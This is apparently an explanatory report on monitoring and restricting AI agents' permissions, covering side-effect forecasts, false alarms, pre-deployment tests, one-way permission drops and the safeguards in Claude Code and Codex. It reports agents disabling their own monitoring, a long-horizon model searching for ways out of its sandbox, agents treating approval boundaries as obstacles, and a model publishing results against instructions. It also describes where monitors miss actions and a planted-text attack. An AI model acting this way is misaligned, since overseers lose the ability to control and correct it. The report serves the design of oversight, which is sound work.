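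One proposal is for the agent to follow the learned model's advice only if the predicted advantage is greater than a bound on the errors that matter for that choice, and otherwise to gather more evidence. On three tool-use benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time on its own, 50.8% when it always followed the learned model, and 91.6% with this rule.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured the same problem in a small grid world where an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that described the world mattered for the task. Two models of this world differed by 1% in total error, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were in the numbers that didn't matter, and 37% of the time with the other.

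In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a model on random movements, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned what happens when the agent picks up the key, and planning with it always failed. They therefore recommend measuring errors on the events that decide the outcome. Someone has to know which events those are, because they tried to estimate from data which parts of the world mattered and did not succeed.

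*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in larger models that plan from images. In 6 of 16 model-task combinations, correcting the smaller part of the prediction error improved the ranking of actions more than correcting the larger part.

These results are another reason to test forecasts of serious side effects separately, and they suggest choosing the ones that would change a decision.

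### False alarms

A trigger can also restrict an agent that is doing nothing wrong. In Hong's experiments, one robot's detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. A CUSUM test raised them in more than 95% of such runs, because the model's prediction errors varied too much even in normal conditions.

Harmless surprises can also keep the restriction from triggering when it should. If many edits cause a sheet to recalculate a total that the agent left out of its forecast, the agent could lose its permission within a few edits. The owner can tell the monitor to ignore such changes, but a serious miss might then go unnoticed among them.

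Suppose a firm has 100 agents that each make 50 edits a day, and one edit in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. The firm would have five false alarms a day. If each one leaves about 80 edits for a person to handle at three minutes each, the firm loses about 20 hours of work a day.

More supervision can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a certain number of reviews and then becomes steadily less so. With that number set to 50, sending the reviewer 72% of the 125 test actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all 125 let 39% through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from measurements of real people, but other evidence suggests that people do tire of constant requests.

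Operators may switch the protection off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, agents had acted on automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Asking users for approval doesn't guarantee protection either. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own permission rules. Agents working under those rules carried out 148 actions beyond their task, and the participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

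An owner should set a limit on false alarms based on what people will tolerate, and have the monitor record every time someone overrides a restriction. Frequent overrides suggest that the trigger is too sensitive or its restrictions are too broad.

### Checks before deployment

The owner can look for each of these failures in a test copy of the software before the agent starts work.

| Failure | What to try | What to measure |
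|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | Raise the miss rate from 2% to 10% over 1, 50, 200 and 1,000 edits, and make it rise and fall in another run | Edits that the agent makes before the trigger acts |
| Irreversible actions | Attempt a forbidden deletion with every tool the agent has | Any attempt that succeeds |
| Unrecorded effects | Plant hidden side effects, including late ones and ones in other systems | Share that the monitor records |
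| Changed beliefs | Ask test users what they think the sheet says after an edit | Share who are wrong |
| Wrong error measure | Stage the rare events that would change a decision | Forecast errors on those events alone |
| False alarms | Run ordinary work with nothing wrong | Alarms, hours lost and overrides |

The slow-decline test needs healthy runs for comparison, since a trigger that always fires would catch every decline. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes a good design that alternates clean and drifting runs and compares two monitors, each of which raises false alarms in at most 5% of clean runs. One monitor watched only for a forbidden action, while the other compared all of the agent's behaviour with expected behaviour. The second warned earlier, although the researchers had designed the drift to begin with harmless changes.

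Agents vary from one run to the next, so a single healthy run isn't enough either. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeating the same tasks many times to find out how much variation is normal.

Planting side effects gives a direct estimate of how many the monitor misses. If 60 are planted and the monitor records them all, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of effects of that kind, but people can plant only the effects they have thought of.

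*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for putting an upper limit on the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. Like the betting test, the limit stays valid however often the tester checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it is low enough. In experiments with real coding sessions, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. When an imperfect automatic judge did most of the labelling, only 896 sessions needed a reliable label, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943. The limit holds only if the agent's real work resembles the test sessions or differs from them in a known way. It also doesn't measure how much damage a new kind of failure would do, so a 10% limit might be acceptable for drafts but not for deletions.

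## Should the agent restrict itself, or should something outside it do so?

The self-restriction rule involves four jobs: forecasting what an action will change, checking the forecasts against what happened, deciding to restrict, and enforcing the restriction. An agent can be trusted with some of these jobs more than others, so the owner can split them between the agent and the monitor.

The agent has to contribute to the forecast because it knows what it is about to do. A separate critic could state the probabilities, which would remove the agent's incentive to misreport them, but the critic would still need to see the agent's plan. Forecasting errors are also tolerable, since the rule exists to detect them.

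Judging the forecasts mostly means comparing the declared list with the recorded changes and updating the betting test, which ordinary software can do. An agent would do this less reliably. The household agent, for example, dropped its bread and concluded that it had eaten it.

The agent and an outside monitor can share the job of deciding when to restrict the agent. A needless restriction usually does less harm than an undeserved permission, so it makes sense to let the agent restrict itself but not overrule the monitor's restrictions.

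The agent shouldn't enforce the restriction at all, because the restriction would then last only as long as the agent respected it.

### What the agent knows that a monitor doesn't

A monitor often sees only part of an agent's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's commands by reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up, whereas the agent could check the output.

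The agent can also stop sooner than an outside monitor can stop it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The review runs separately from the agent's work, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. In the earlier schedule, the office agent caused undeclared emails at edits 6, 15 and 22, and the monitor removed its permission after edit 22. If the agent had realised at edit 6 that it knew nothing about email rules, it could have stopped editing and avoided the later emails.

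Some actions have no reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may work freely. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't see them. Unless another monitor covers those actions, the only protections are the sandbox's limits and the agent's own caution.

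An agent that knows its permissions can also plan around them, for example by archiving a record instead of deleting it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that existing mechanisms don't give an agent's planner this information. The paper also cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. An agent that could give up unneeded permissions at the start of a task would reduce the damage it could do before any forecast proved wrong.

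### Why the agent can't be the only judge

These advantages depend on the agent noticing its mistake. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the reasons for dangerous actions, such as believing that a resource is only for testing when other people share it. An agent with that belief will think the action is safe and see no need to restrict itself. An office agent that doesn't know email rules exist will leave them out of both its forecast and its assessment.

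The agent also has a different goal from the monitor. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic's engineers gave the classifier these explanations and the tools' outputs, it did worse on cases where agents had exceeded their instructions.

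An agent that can remove its own permissions may be able to restore them. If the permission to edit is a line in a settings file that the agent can change, the agent can delete the line and later put it back. According to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work.

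Greater persistence makes this problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a model built for very long tasks often kept looking for a way out.

### When an agent doubts its own conclusion

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an agent can become worse at telling good reasoning from bad if it abandons a forecast because it judges the forecast unreliable. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it. For example, an agent would be epistemically akratic if it still believed that an edit was safe but judged that its evidence didn't support that belief.

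One remedy is a veto, which makes the agent drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Agolli tests this on 1,000 imaginary conclusions. A reliable evaluator has warned that the reasoning behind each one is probably faulty, without pointing to a specific error. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses one point, and dropping a conclusion scores zero.

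An agent that drops everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. With no other information, the agent should therefore obey the warnings. But suppose it also has an internal signal present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

In Agolli's example, the signal determines which conclusions the agent keeps, but the agent has no access to the signal when it assesses itself. It relies instead on a separate, fallible check of the reasoning.

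| Signal | Self-assessment | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

A self-assessment can be right most of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent. Here, the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The veto therefore lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

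This result depends heavily on the penalty for mistakes. If keeping an unsound conclusion loses w points instead of 1, keeping the 101 disputed conclusions is worth 57 − 44w points, which is positive only when w is below about 1.3. In office work, a mistake usually costs much more than 1.3 times what a correct action saves. Suppose a direct edit saves €3 of a reviewer's time, and an undeclared email costs €20 to sort out. Acting on 101 forecasts like the disputed ones would save €171 and cost €880, so the agent should heed its doubts and leave those edits to a reviewer.

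The agent doesn't have to abandon the forecasts, though. Agolli proposes a principle called Comparative Authority, under which a negative self-assessment is a reason to examine a conclusion but not automatically a reason to drop it. The self-assessment should be able to force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that this helps when the two disagree. It can have more authority over actions than over beliefs, for example by delaying an irreversible step.

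In the example, if each check subtracts 0.2 points and always finds the truth, the agent gets 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8 points by checking the disputed conclusions, compared with 13 by using them unchecked and 0 by dropping them. The earlier schedule does something similar when the restricted agent forecasts the effects of edits a person makes.

The numbers are invented, and Agolli doesn't claim that any current system fits the example. The closest evidence Agolli cites is an experiment by Orgad and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on a language model's internal states was better than the model at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The classifier scored 0.85 and the model 0.74, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The experiment measured whether the answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound.

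The argument also shows why the agent needs an outside record of its results. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a firm paid an invoice twice, but identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent then rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment, this time correctly. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether to trust the conclusion or the self-assessment, but a record of how past disagreements turned out could.

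An alarm from the monitor is a similar warning, since it indicates that the agent's forecasts about edits have been poor but doesn't identify an error in the next forecast. The agent must not be free to dismiss an alarm on the grounds that its forecast is right, because it could dismiss every alarm that way. Rewarding the agent whenever its self-assessment agrees with its conclusions would not solve this, because the agent could learn to approve of whatever it concludes.

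### Keeping authority outside a system that adapts

Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id* (2026) makes a broader case for external control. It proposes giving agents a "drive", a component that keeps adapting after deployment and determines whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing. Shkolnikov argues that authority must stay outside the drive because the drive might learn to do whatever keeps it going.

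A small experiment illustrates the risk. A very simple program controls a simulated organism as it moves around a dish. Each program lasts longer when the organism is near food, and when a program expires, a mutated copy of a surviving one takes over. Nothing tells the programs to look for food. In one version, they could have used sensors to steer towards food, but selection favoured a constant backward push. Combined with some built-in guidance, this push happened to hold the organism just inside the feeding area.

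If keeping a permission helps an agent continue, adaptation could favour any behaviour that protects the permission, including behaviour nobody expected. Shkolnikov concludes that the adaptive part of an agent must not be able to enlarge its permissions, create credentials, erase the record of its actions or authorise irreversible steps. The adaptive part may choose what to attempt, but an external system decides which attempts go ahead.

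This is an argument, not an experimental result. The simulated organism had no permissions, and Shkolnikov lists agents exceeding their authority among the risks the experiment didn't test. But the conclusion also follows from an older security principle, separation of duties. *L3M* (2026), which presents software for running self-improving agents, applies this principle by preventing anyone who can produce an effect from also authorising it. For example, an agent may edit a file of build commands, but only a person can approve the file. The approval covers the exact text the person read, so any later edit cancels it. *L3M* also includes a theorem that no agent can grant authority to itself.

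These restrictions concern gaining authority. They leave room for an agent to give some up.

### Permissions an agent can drop but not take back

The owner could let the agent hand a permission to the monitor, which returns it only under rules that the agent doesn't control. The table compares this one-way restriction with the two extremes.

| Job | Full self-restriction | One-way restriction | Full external control |
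|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Agent | Agent | Agent or critic |
| Judging the forecasts | Agent | Monitor, though the agent may report doubts | Monitor |
| Deciding to restrict | Agent | Agent or monitor | Monitor |
| Enforcing and restoring | Agent | Monitor or owner | Monitor or owner |

Full self-restriction is the easiest to set up and might be acceptable for drafts, where a lapse does little harm. Full external control works even if the agent never detects a problem, but it doesn't use the agent's own information. One-way restriction uses that information without relying on it, because the monitor can still impose restrictions if the agent doesn't.

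This design fits the fixed ceiling that Zhang and Zhang propose. With a separate limit for the agent, the permissions in force would be

owner's ceiling ∩ monitor's limit ∩ agent's own limit

where ∩ means that an action has to be within all three. If the owner and the monitor both allow edits, but the agent has given up edits to linked sheets, it can edit only the others.

If the agent needs 80 clean edits to regain a permission it gave up voluntarily, it has a strong incentive never to give one up. The owner could make the permission easier to regain, for instance by requiring only that a person confirm the cause is fixed. But the monitor must keep the agent's betting total unchanged in the meantime. Otherwise, an agent one miss away from an alarm could drop the permission, regain it the easier way and start again with a clean record.

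The agent might also drop a permission at a bad moment, such as halfway through a stock transfer, so the monitor should first let it complete or reverse the transfer. An attacker could plant text in a file that persuades the agent to give up permissions it needs. This would interrupt the work, but the owner could restore the permissions. Helper agents are a more serious problem. *L3M* guarantees that when an agent creates a helper, the helper has no more authority than the agent. But a helper created before the agent gave up a permission might still hold it, so the monitor has to restrict existing helpers too.

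There is little research on revoking agents' permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. It found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while an agent is running.

### What current products do

The programming agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, rely on something other than the working agent to judge actions and enforce limits. Codex runs on a user's computer in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A separate agent can review requests to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code's classifier blocks, among other things, the agent's attempts to change its own permission settings.

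OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains when Codex stops an agent that keeps making requests the reviewer refuses. The table compares this with Claude Code and with OpenAI's misalignment monitoring.

| System | What sets off the restriction | What happens | How work can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session | The agent needs manual approval | The user approves actions |
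| Codex with Auto-review | Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews of one turn | The turn ends | The user can approve one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | The monitor suspects that the agent has misread its instructions | The conversation stops | There is no general way to resume it |

None of these systems uses side-effect forecasts. They respond to requests or behaviour that look dangerous, so an agent whose ordinary edits keep triggering unexpected emails might never activate them. The count in Codex also covers only one turn, but the self-restriction rule needs a record that lasts beyond one turn.

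External reviewers also make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and that testers found ways to mislead it. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the working agent. In Anthropic's engineering tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

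### Other responses to a miss

Removing a permission is one of several responses to wrong forecasts. The owner could instead correct the forecasts, review the agent's work more closely, undo the damage or retrain the agent.

Correcting the forecasts is the simplest option. If the agent keeps forecasting 2% and the true rate is 10%, the monitor can multiply its forecasts by five. But the right factor is hard to find from a short record. Five misses in fifty edits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Correction can also amount to removing the permission. If the agent forecasts 2% for every edit and the monitor raises each forecast to 10%, a gate that blocks edits above 5% will block them all.

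Closer review lets the agent keep working, but its value depends on the reviewer. In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 89% of them and didn't get worse as sessions went on. But the text of those commands made the danger clear. A change to a delivery date looks harmless, and a reviewer who, like the agent, doesn't know that the sheet sends emails will approve it. Review helps most when the reviewer has information that the agent lacks, such as the tool's effect contract.

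Undoing a change doesn't make the next forecast better, and it may come too late. In one incident OpenAI describes, a model posted its results publicly although the user had told it to share them only in an internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

Retraining can fix the cause, but it takes time, and most firms that use an agent can't retrain the model behind it. They can usually make a smaller fix by adding the missing fact to the agent's instructions. Either way, the agent should show that its forecasts are now accurate before it gets its permission back.

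These responses work best together, but the owner can restrict the agent before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI did much the same after its long-running model took several unwanted actions. It suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that could pause its work. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored access only after this check, for limited internal use.
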